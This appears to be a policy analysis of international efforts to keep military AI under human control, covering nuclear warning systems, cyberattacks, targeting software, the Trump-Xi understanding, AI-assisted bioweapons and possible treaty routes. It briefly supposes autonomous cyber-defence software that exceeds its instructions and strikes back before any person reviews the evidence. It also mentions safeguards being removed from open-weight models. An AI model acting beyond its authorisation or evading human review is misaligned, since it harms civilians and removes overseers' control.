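Satellites can count missiles, but the Future of Life Institute points out that algorithms are invisible, and it calls transparency about them a goal for the distant future. New START allowed up to 18 inspections a year, but inspectors could look at missiles and warheads, not the computers behind them. Inspecting warning software would raise the same problems as inspecting a drone's software.

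Nuclear powers have made unverifiable promises before. In January 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their long-range missiles at each other's countries. Neither side could check this, and crews could have restored the old targets within minutes. The agreement still had some value, since a missile launched by accident would have been more likely to fall into the ocean. A pledge of human control could similarly make accidents less likely if a government means to keep it, but it would give little protection against a government that does not.

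Other states can observe some signs of human control over nuclear weapons. States can publish their doctrines, as the Future of Life Institute suggests, and a national law is harder to change in secret than an instruction to a software team. In December 2024 the US Congress made it national policy that carrying out a president's nuclear decision must require human action, although this does not cover the steps before the decision. Governments could also invite foreign officers to watch an exercise in which a warning centre receives a false alarm, to see whether the staff can reject it. The host could script the exercise, but it would at least have to keep trained people at those posts. After an actual false alarm, a state could use an existing crisis channel to explain which sensors had failed and who had noticed.

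The Future of Life Institute considers a joint declaration by the five permanent members achievable because it believes each has already made such a statement, alone or in a small group. None of the texts compared above contains a pledge from Russia, so Russia would probably have to change its position the most. A declaration that only repeated the Biden-Xi sentence would add Britain, France and Russia to a promise about the fourth step. Adding a few words on assessment would be more useful. They would commit each state to have a person judge every alarm, using at least two sensors that do not share software, before it reaches the leader. The dialogue announced in Shenzhen could take up that wording, although Britain and France would have to be brought in separately.

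## Human control of cyberattacks and other military uses of AI

A demand for human control of "offensive weapons" can cover much more than the autonomous weapons under discussion in Geneva. A country could keep people in charge of its nuclear forces and armed drones and still let software attack a rival's power grid. The demand can include cyberattacks by AI agents, software that recommends targets to human crews, and AI that helps someone make a biological weapon. Different rules apply to each of these uses, and governments wrote most of those rules before the technology existed.

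### What existing law covers

An AI agent that attacks a network may find a weakness, break in, steal passwords and shut a system down, choosing each step itself. The UN Charter forbids such an attack if its effects amount to a use of force, and the laws of war apply to it during an armed conflict. In 2015 the General Assembly endorsed eleven voluntary norms for cyberspace, including one against unlawfully damaging another state's critical infrastructure. These rules concern the effects of an attack, and none requires a person to decide on it.

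Target-recommendation software searches drone video, phone records and other intelligence, then gives officers a list of people or buildings to attack. It falls outside the CCW group's definition of an autonomous weapon if a person chooses the target and fires. The laws of war still require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, but they set no minimum time for this check.

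In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported that Israeli officers in Gaza had often spent about 20 seconds on each man marked by a program called Lavender. According to its sources, the officers knew that about 10 per cent of the program's choices were wrong. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its analysts checked each target independently. A rule that required only human approval would allow an officer to spend either 20 seconds or ten minutes on each recommendation. If the magazine's figures were right, an officer spending 20 seconds could approve 1,440 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, including about 144 mistakes. An officer spending ten minutes would review only 48, about five of them mistaken, and would have a much better chance of noticing the errors.

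Such software may already be central to some wars. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that AI now has a key role on the battlefield and cited AI-directed strikes in the US-Israeli war with Iran, The Straits Times reported. Chen was describing a war fought by a rival of China, and "AI-directed" could mean anything from sorting video to choosing targets.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

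Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, from which the campaign group took its name, requires a state to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare and determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Such a review could find that some of these systems would be unlawful before anyone uses them. For a targeting program, reviewers might ask how often it mistakes civilians for fighters, in what surroundings its developers tested it, and how much time officers will have to check the results.

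The United States never joined the protocol, although it reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Russia and China are parties, but the protocol does not require states to publish their reviews, so other governments cannot tell how thorough the reviews are. It is also debatable whether a program that only recommends targets counts as a means or method of warfare, and a government that thinks it does not could skip the review.

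Software updates can also make a legal review out of date. For example, lawyers might approve a targeting program in January, and a contractor might replace its model in March. A treaty could require a new review after any change that might affect which targets the software recommends. The CCW group's draft had a provision on modified weapons, but governments removed it in September 2026.

### The limits that Sisson and Jiang proposed

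The American researcher Melanie Sisson and her Chinese colleague Tianjiao Jiang proposed more specific limits that month in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Sisson wants to let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. According to The Straits Times, her reason is that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or be taken over by an intruder. The country under attack might be unable to tell whether its rival had ordered it.

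Jiang proposes explicit bans on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons and on AI autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He also wants protection for critical infrastructure, including energy, finance and health care. Under Sisson's limit, a general could still order an AI agent to black out a city. Jiang's protections could prohibit that if governments wrote them to cover attacks that people order.

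He also asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. Jiang, in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, acknowledges that researchers must first study military applications to learn what such control looks like in practice. Xiao, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, suggests that the two countries start with a hierarchy of risks, an idea she takes from Sisson. The countries could then agree on the most dangerous cases without waiting for a definition that fits every weapon.

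### A defence that strikes back by itself

Automatic cyber defence is a hard case for both proposals. Suppose an air force has software that is authorised to disable any foreign computer attacking its network. The software detects an intruder, blocks it, and two seconds later wipes the server from which the attack came. Criminals in a third country had hijacked that server, which belongs to a power company in a rival country. The company's engineers lose control of part of the grid.

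The rival's government sees an attack on its electricity supply. If it has similar software, that software may strike back before anyone has investigated. If each response took three seconds, the two systems would exchange ten strikes in half a minute, before an officer could reach a hotline.

The table applies the two proposals to what the software might do. It assumes that Jiang's civilian protections cover automatic attacks.

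| Action | Sisson's limit | Jiang's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the intruder inside its own network | Allowed | Allowed |
| Wipes a rented foreign server that no essential service uses | Allowed | Allowed |
| Wipes the power company's server | Prohibited, if the server counts as strategic infrastructure | Prohibited |
| Disables a computer in a nuclear command system | Prohibited | Prohibited |
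| Disables the same computer after an officer approves | Allowed | Outside the ban on autonomous attacks |

The air force could argue that it had complied with Sisson's limit, either because a counterattack doesn't "start" anything when the intruder acted first, or because the officer who switched the software on that morning started every later counterattack. Negotiators would have to exclude both readings, for example by requiring a person to review the evidence about the target before approving each action outside the state's own networks.

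Even with careful wording, the software may fail to identify which row of the table applies, because the power company's server could look like any other machine from outside. The ICRC has been working on a digital emblem, a machine-readable counterpart of the red cross, which would help software recognise hospitals and relief organisations. Governments could mark power companies in a similar way, although attackers might then put the mark on their own servers.

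Nuclear command systems are harder to mark. India and Pakistan have agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations and exchange lists of them every January. No government would hand over a similar list of its nuclear command computers, because the other side could use it to find where to break in. Some of those computers may also serve conventional forces, so an attack meant to disrupt an air campaign could reach nuclear communications by mistake.

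The limit is therefore safest at the edge of a state's own network. Software could block intruders and disconnect machines inside the network without approval, but a person would have to authorise any action outside it. Military commanders would object that an attack can do a lot of damage while an officer reads the evidence. They would be right when one foreign server controls thousands of hijacked computers and blocking them individually is too slow. An officer could authorise action against that server in advance for a limited time, perhaps an hour, much as a commander limits the area and duration of a drone's mission.

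Neither proposal clearly deals with intrusions that have not yet caused damage. American officials have said that Chinese hackers hid in US energy and water networks to be able to disrupt them in a conflict. China denied this. A limit on attacks would not apply until somebody used that access. An AI agent only spying on a nuclear command system can look just like one preparing to disable it, so the two governments would do better to ban autonomous intrusions into such systems for any purpose.

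Jiang's approach would be easier to verify. A victim can often see which systems an attacker hit, but only the attacker knows whether a person approved the attack. If an attacker broke a ban on certain targets, the victim's own records would contain evidence of the breach, even if the victim could not prove who was responsible.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in November

The broadest promise of human control came from the meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, if the American account is right. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it to CNBC the next day, using the administration's term "SI", for superintelligence. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, he said people should always be "involved" in "any military decisions that SI makes". He also ruled out letting SI be "autonomous for major military actions".

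The Chinese account is much vaguer. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The report mentions neither military decisions nor an agreement with Trump on the subject. China had used nearly the same words after the September summit, according to Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Beijing has published nothing that contradicts Bessent's account, but its official report doesn't confirm it either.

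VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. Nor has either government explained how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out. Several things remain undefined:

- "Major" could refer to the number of people at risk, the type of weapon or the political consequences. A cyberattack that blacks out a city without killing anyone might or might not qualify. Bessent also spoke of "any" military decisions, which would include minor ones.
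- "Involved" could describe an officer who studies the evidence for an hour or one who approves a list of 500 targets with a single click. The phrase "decisions that SI makes" even suggests that the machine may decide while a person takes part in some way.
- There is no agreed text, so the governments could later remember different promises, and translators have no wording to compare.
- Neither side has proposed a way to check whether the other keeps the agreement.

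The 2024 Biden-Xi statement was far narrower, covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but both governments published it. The new understanding would be a considerable advance if they published it too. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put it in writing.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He also noted a lack of concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war. American and Chinese officers could work through such cases together, including the automatic counterattack, before their governments chose the wording of any definition.

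Lonergan suggests judging the US-China arrangements announced in September as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. She does not consider them arms control because they have no enforcement or verification. The November understanding fits the same description. It can still be useful, because a government has fewer reasons to assume the worst when its rival has told it where people make the decisions. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) argued in May that the two countries could agree on measures against accidents without unrealistic limits on military innovation.

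Meanwhile, both countries are expanding their military use of AI. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to expand the use of AI and drones. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgement and accountability in the American armed forces, but Congress has not passed them. Such a law could define "involved" in at least one of the two countries.

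### Resolutions, summits and a voluntary declaration

In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI beyond autonomous weapons by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. The resolution, led by the Netherlands and South Korea, affirmed that international law applies to AI in the military domain and asked the Secretary-General for a report on the opportunities and risks. Another resolution in December 2025 called for informal exchanges among governments in Geneva in 2026. The United States supported the first resolution but voted against the second.

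Neither resolution bans anything or defines human control. They have mainly let governments without advanced armed forces take part in the discussion. Treaty negotiators could use the Secretary-General's report to decide which military uses need rules, since the Assembly asked him to focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons.

Outside the UN, the Netherlands and South Korea began a series of voluntary summits on responsible military AI. More than 50 countries, including the United States and China, supported a general call to action at The Hague in February 2023. The summits' texts became more practical over the next three years, but the two leading military powers stopped endorsing them. China declined to endorse the more detailed Seoul blueprint in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document,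 and neither the United States nor China was among them.

The United States used the summit at The Hague to launch the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that endorse it promise legal reviews, rigorous testing, senior oversight of the most consequential uses, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. Almost 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. According to the Irregular Warfare Center, an American defence research body, the declaration remains in place but appears to receive little attention. There is little reason to expect the United States to persuade more states to join.

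### The UN disarmament institute's centre

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) set up a Center of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in summer 2026. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) calls it the UN's first permanent platform for these issues. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France have all contributed money. The United States and Russia had voted against the 2025 resolution, but they may find the centre easier to accept because it can study the subject without asking them to change anything.

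The centre's forum, which opened in October, brings together people from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups. Robin Geiss, UNIDIR's director, was vague about what the forum would do, but the centre is also drafting voluntary guidelines for companies that develop military AI and studying how armed groups misuse the technology. The guidelines could matter a good deal for systems that recommend targets, because designers decide whether an officer sees the evidence behind a recommendation or only a name and a score.

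Geiss also said it was "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control", because AI is spreading into so many military tasks. The forum could examine those tasks one by one and describe what a person must know and be able to do in each. Governments could then put those descriptions into a treaty, which would be more precise than saying a person must be "involved".

### AI and biological weapons

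In September, Dario Amodei suggested to the Security Council a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments are more likely to agree to this than to limits on cyberattacks, because no major government openly claims a right to biological weapons, while all the leading military powers want to be able to attack networks.

The ban would add little protection against a military laboratory or terrorist group that used AI to design a pathogen, because the Biological Weapons Convention and Resolution 1540 already cover biological weapons made by any method.

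The responsibility of a company whose model helps a stranger is much less clear. Suppose someone asks a chatbot why a virus will not grow in the laboratory, and the answer solves the problem. If he wants the virus for an attack, he has committed a crime in most countries. The company did not intend to help him, and the convention does not specify for governments what precautions it should have taken. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, from the American-Chinese dialogue in which Sisson and Jiang take part, also discusses such groups and individuals.

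A useful agreement would therefore require precautions before anybody tries to build a weapon. It could require developers to test their models with expert biologists, stop the models from helping with the most dangerous steps, and protect the weights from theft. The rules would also need to cover specialised biological design tools, which propose new proteins or genetic sequences. These tools may need far less computing power than a frontier model, so a duty that applied only above a computation threshold would miss many of them.

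Another precaution applies when someone orders the DNA needed to make a design. The supplier can compare the order with known dangerous sequences, but many countries do not require this. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software failed to recognise them. The team did not make the proteins, so it could not show that they would work. After developers improved the software, it still missed about 3 per cent of the designs most likely to remain toxic. An agreement could require screening in every country, so that a customer refused in one could not order from another, and regular updates to the software.

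Biologists may object that the same information helps them develop vaccines, and they are right that a model should not refuse every question about viruses. Vetted laboratories could use a less restricted version, as long as the vetting did not exclude qualified researchers in poorer countries. Vetting would not help with models whose weights are public, because users can remove the safeguards.

Checking compliance would remain difficult. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and negotiations on a verification protocol collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. In September 2025 Trump told the General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but he did not explain how it would work. It would be easier for inspectors to confirm that a company had tested its model and screened its customers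 than to confirm that no laboratory anywhere was making a weapon.

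## Who supports a treaty, who opposes it, and which routes remain

Most governments now raise AI at the UN, but few have asked for a treaty. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), 128 of the 194 speeches in the Assembly's September debate mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier. A government that mentions AI may only be asking for investment. The two leading AI countries also disagree about what the UN should do.

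### The United States

The Trump administration opposes any international body with power over AI. On 23 September, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control for superintelligence". MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reports that he wanted each country's own representatives to make its rules. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* adds that he did not object to talks between governments as long as they did not "drift towards global governance".

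The United States had already offered an alternative in June. At a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on technology supply chains, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity. He urged governments to seek "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships among free-market economies, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

Trump sounded more flexible in November, after the Democrats won both houses of Congress. He told CBS that he did not mind safety rules and could work with Democrats on them, as long as the rules did not put the United States at a serious disadvantage against China. Refresher's Czech report *Trump mění postoj k umělé inteligenci* notes that he did not say which rules he would support. But he was talking about American rules, and at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November he opposed "any form of globalist regulation",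 according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

The election makes American legislation more likely but does little for a treaty. Only the president can submit a treaty to the Senate, where two thirds of the senators voting must approve it. The Democrats will have a 56-44 Senate majority, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If all 100 senators voted, they would need 11 Republican votes, and Trump could still decline to ratify.

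### China and its new organisation

China wants the UN to be the "main channel" for governing AI, its envoy in Vienna said in April (Xinhua's *Envoy* (2026)). At the Security Council, Ambassador Fu Cong called for stronger regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He also attacked "certain major Powers" for protecting their technological edge through monopoly, and said AI should not become a "rich people's game", dpa-AFX reported. None of these statements commits China to binding limits on its own developers. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China only as "not opposed" to international oversight within a UN framework.

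China has also founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed the agreement to create it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). China was the first to ratify the agreement, and the number of founding countries has since risen to 38, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. No G7 or EU country had joined at the launch (The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*).

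Anna Sytnik, a Russian specialist on the BRICS group of countries, describes the rules of the WAICO agreement in an article for the newspaper Kommersant. Each member has one vote in the council, which decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority. The organisation deals only with civilian AI. It can help coordinate technical standards, but it has no permanent body of independent scientists. Members must settle disputes by consultation because the agreement provides no compulsory arbitration. The agreement also sets no limit on how much of the budget a single donor can supply. Under these rules, WAICO could train officials and share technology, but it has no inspectors and could not force China to do anything.

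Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi proposed in 2023 (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). By contrast, Sytnik reports that American officials have drafted a warning that countries in both WAICO and Pax Silica, such as Kazakhstan, could lose their place in the American coalition. Fu told the Security Council that rival blocs would produce incompatible technical standards. WAICO could also have that effect if it adopts standards without any Western members.

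### Britain, France, the EU and Canada

Britain has the most definite plan. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which G20 leaders would agree at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four safeguards: human control with the ability to intervene, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of companies, and public benefit. Britain is putting this agreement ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This puts Burnham at a disadvantage, because he will be asking other governments to agree to duties that he has not yet imposed on companies in Britain.

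France argues that AI belongs before the Security Council because it makes knowledge useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks easier to obtain. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called there for an international framework to regulate the technology, Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported. The European Union already has its AI Act, and Commission president Ursula von der Leyen signed the Finland-Norway call, which does not ask for a treaty. Canadian prime minister Mark Carney has suggested a global body for "technological stability" that would help set rules and limits, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, a Greek summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. According to the same article, the governments pressing hardest for controls mostly use AI made elsewhere.

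### Developing countries

Western governments at first treated AI at the UN mainly as a question of human rights, while many developing countries wanted to discuss economic development and access. Renata Dwan told Goldberg that some suspected that AI safety rules would become another non-proliferation treaty. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets only five countries keep nuclear weapons. An AI treaty that stopped new countries from training powerful models, while letting American and Chinese companies keep theirs, could draw the same complaint.

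Dwan now sees more agreement that governments need to discuss safety. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, says dangers arise wherever somebody uses AI without safeguards or an understanding of local conditions, not only in frontier laboratories. He spoke ahead of an AI safety summit in Barbados, which was not meant to negotiate rules (Goldberg, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*).

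Developing countries do not act as a bloc on an AI treaty. Kenya and South Africa signed the Finland-Norway call, while Indonesia and Laos joined WAICO. Any of them might ask for something in return for supporting a treaty, such as computing power, trained staff or a share in testing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly promised its members access to peaceful nuclear technology, and many of them think the nuclear powers never fully kept their side of the bargain.

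### The argument against a treaty

A full argument for the American position needs four premises. American officials have publicly stated versions of the last two, and opponents of AI treaties often add the first two.

1. Rivals would cheat.
2. Nobody could see them cheating.
3. A country that restrained itself would therefore lose its lead.
4. Regulators do not know enough about AI to write sensible rules.

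The fear of cheating has a precedent. The Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme ever built. The best reply is that a government willing to cheat would build the same weapons without a treaty. A treaty does harm only if it leads other governments to weaken their defences. A country can also benefit from carrying out some duties alone. If American companies stop their models from helping terrorists with pathogens, Americans are safer even if Chinese companies do nothing.

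Cheating with software in a drone or with small groups of chips would be invisible, but parties to a treaty need to detect only violations large enough to matter, and early enough to respond. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar station that the Soviet Union was building near Krasnoyarsk, in breach of the treaty on missile defences. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989, before the station ever operated. A data centre with 100,000 chips is about as hard to hide as that station, although developers may eventually need only much smaller sites.

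The premise about the lead matters most to Trump, who told the General Assembly that whoever wins superintelligence wins. How strong the premise is depends on the size of the lead and on what the treaty restricts. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and a treaty requires a month of tests before each release. If only the Americans obey, but their engineers work on the next model during the tests, the lead falls to seven months and stays there. If both countries obey, it remains eight. But if a treaty stopped all development for one month in every three, a country that obeyed alone would lose four months a year, and the eight-month lead would be gone in two years. Trump also says the United States leads "by a lot". If he is right, it would still be ahead after a month of tests, though the tests could erase a lead of only one month.

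According to Reuters, Kratsios told the Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." Most governments do lack the necessary staff, but officials would learn from incident reports and access to models, which is a reason to begin with those duties. Developers cannot fully explain their models' behaviour either. If that rules out regulation, it should also count against releasing the models. Kratsios told the same meeting that his government had worked with frontier laboratories on testing, so at least one government knows enough to start.

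Despite these replies, the objections remain serious for a treaty to halt development, because one undetected violation could decide the outcome. They are weak against a treaty on reporting and testing.

### The claim that only a treaty can stop a race

Supporters of a treaty sometimes argue that everyone would prefer to slow down but nobody will do so alone, that national laws cannot reach foreign rivals, and that voluntary promises break under competition. They conclude that only a treaty can stop the race. Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, shows that this argument depends heavily on what governments want. Suppose two governments each choose between racing and restraint.

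| Each government's preferences | Name | What a treaty could do |
|---|---|---|
| It would most like to race while the other holds back, but prefers joint restraint to a joint race | Prisoner's dilemma | Secure joint restraint, if the parties can detect and punish cheating |
| It would most like joint restraint, and races only from fear that the other will | Assurance game | Help, although credible promises and openness might be enough |
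| It prefers a joint race to joint restraint | Deadlock | Very little |

The argument for a treaty assumes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would prefer mutual restraint to a race. Trump's speeches suggest a deadlock instead, in which he prefers to race because he expects to win. Still, he and Xi have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, so they appear to want restraint on some dangers even while they race on everything else. A treaty could cover those dangers first.

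National laws could also do more than treaty supporters admit. Nearly all frontier developers are in the United States and China, so similar laws in those two countries could slow them without a treaty. Either country could repeal its law a year later, but governments can leave treaties too. A treaty's advantage is that it usually requires a state to give months of notice before leaving, which gives the others time to react.

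Voluntary promises have a poor record in AI, where companies have weakened commitments they made in Seoul in 2024. Governments have sometimes done better. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad and at sea. Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar steps eight days later. The two sides withdrew thousands of weapons without a treaty or inspections. American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises, and they had no agreed way to check. These withdrawals also came as the Cold War was ending, while the rivalry over AI continues. Restraint is therefore possible without a treaty, but restraint that has to last through years of rivalry would probably need written terms and some means of checking them.

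### Four treaties made without major powers

If the leading powers will not join, other governments could still write a treaty. They have done this four times since 1997 for weapons that major powers wanted to keep or sell. The table lists votes as for, against and abstaining.

| Treaty | Adoption | In force | Major powers outside | What non-parties have done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty | Oslo, September 1997, no vote | March 1999 | US, Russia, China, India | Most stopped exporting mines, but Russia has used them widely in Ukraine and the US supplied some to Ukraine in 2024 |
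| Convention on Cluster Munitions | Dublin, May 2008, no vote | August 2010 | US, Russia, China, India | The last American manufacturer stopped in 2016, but Russia and Ukraine have used them and the US supplied them to Ukraine from 2023 |
| Arms Trade Treaty | General Assembly, April 2013, 154-3-23 | December 2014 | Russia, India; the US signed but never ratified | China, which had abstained, joined in 2020 |
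| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | UN conference, July 2017, 122-1-1 | January 2021 | All nine nuclear-armed states | None has given up a weapon because of it |

The mine ban grew out of frustration with the CCW, whose parties agreed in May 1996 only to restrict anti-personnel mines. That October Canada invited willing governments to come back and sign a complete ban, and 14 months later they did. The ban affected even countries that had not joined, because buyers disappeared and the weapon became an embarrassment. But armies had other ways to do what mines did. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland later decided that they needed mines after all because they feared Russia, which had never joined. They completed their withdrawals between December 2025 and February 2026.

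If a consensus conference fails, a treaty's supporters can take the text to the General Assembly, as they did with the Arms Trade Treaty. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked that treaty at a UN conference in March 2013, and the Assembly adopted the same text by vote five days later. The vote did not bind the three opponents. China later joined the treaty, but Trump announced in 2019 that the United States would not ratify it.

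The treaty banning nuclear weapons is the most discouraging precedent for AI. The General Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to open negotiations, which the nuclear-armed states did not attend. The United States, Britain and France then declared they would never join. Supporters hope the treaty will slowly make nuclear weapons less acceptable, but it has not yet reduced any arsenal. A treaty on frontier AI without the United States and China would also leave out the states that have most of the technology it is meant to control.

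AI companies want to sell in Europe, Japan and Brazil, so members of such a treaty could set conditions for entering their markets, as the EU already does. Countries like Canada had no such leverage over mine producers, who did not need customers there. Some members might also control essential supplies. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips. A threat to withhold them would exert far more pressure than a declaration, but the United States would probably retaliate, and few governments would want to risk that.

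### Five routes

| Route | Who could block it | Whom it would bind | Next date |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly mandate for negotiations | No state alone | States that ratify the resulting treaty | Assembly session running to September 2027 |
| Treaty among willing states | Nobody outside the group | States that ratify, and foreign companies under their market rules | None set |
| US-China agreement, widened later | Either government | The two countries, then any that join | Trump and Xi meet in Miami in mid-December 2026 |
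| G20 compact | Any member | Nobody legally | Summit on 27-28 November 2027 |
| Global Dialogue | In practice, any major power that rejects the common understandings | Nobody | May 2027 |

A General Assembly mandate would give a treaty the widest legitimacy. With all 193 members voting for or against, supporters would need 97 votes, 77 more than the 20 countries behind the Finland-Norway call. They could get those votes only with the support of developing countries, whose main group at the UN, the G77, has 134 members. A resolution about safety alone might fail. Adding a promise of access to the technology could let it pass easily, but would still not bring in the United States.

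A group of willing states could move faster because its members would already agree. Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, citing Politico, quotes an unnamed source familiar with the British discussions who wants an approach much like a "coalition of the willing". Such a group could draft strict rules and apply them in its own markets. But most frontier models would still come from outside the group, and American companies might offer its citizens older models or none.

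An agreement between the United States and China alone would cover most of the danger. Trump could make it as an executive agreement without the Senate, although a later president could drop it just as easily. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty is an encouraging precedent. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated it in less than a month, and more than 100 other states eventually joined. France and China refused, and continued to test in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Countries that had no part in writing an AI agreement might refuse for similar reasons, especially if it protected the American and Chinese advantage. Washington and Beijing have so far produced a dialogue, a planned incident channel and an unwritten understanding on military AI, so other countries have little to join yet.

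Britain's G20 plan has the advantage of including both powers. G20 agreements have no legal force, but they have changed national law before. In April 2009, during the financial crisis, the group's leaders set up the Financial Stability Board in London. The board has no founding treaty and cannot punish anyone, yet governments wrote many of the banking standards it promoted into their own laws. Carney, who once chaired the board, probably has it in mind as a model for AI. Burnham's chances are worse than this precedent suggests, however, because in 2009 every large economy had already suffered from the crisis and wanted help. Trump does not want international rules for AI, and the United States could block the compact. According to Enikos.gr, Burnham will probably avoid any substantial step in Miami this month and begin private talks instead.

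The Global Dialogue has the least legal force of the five and is the most inclusive, since every UN member can take part. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests that the new co-chairs use the Scientific Panel's work to guide their consultations before the May meeting. Those consultations could at least show which governments would vote for a treaty mandate and what they would want in return.

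Governments can pursue more than one of these routes. Britain could draft incident and testing standards for Manchester, and developing countries could use the Dialogue to state their terms for supporting them. If the United States or China blocked the compact in November 2027, willing states could adopt the same standards as a treaty or take them to the General Assembly, as the supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did in 2013. Those states would benefit from writing the text so that both powers could join later, since China took seven years to change its mind about the Arms Trade Treaty.
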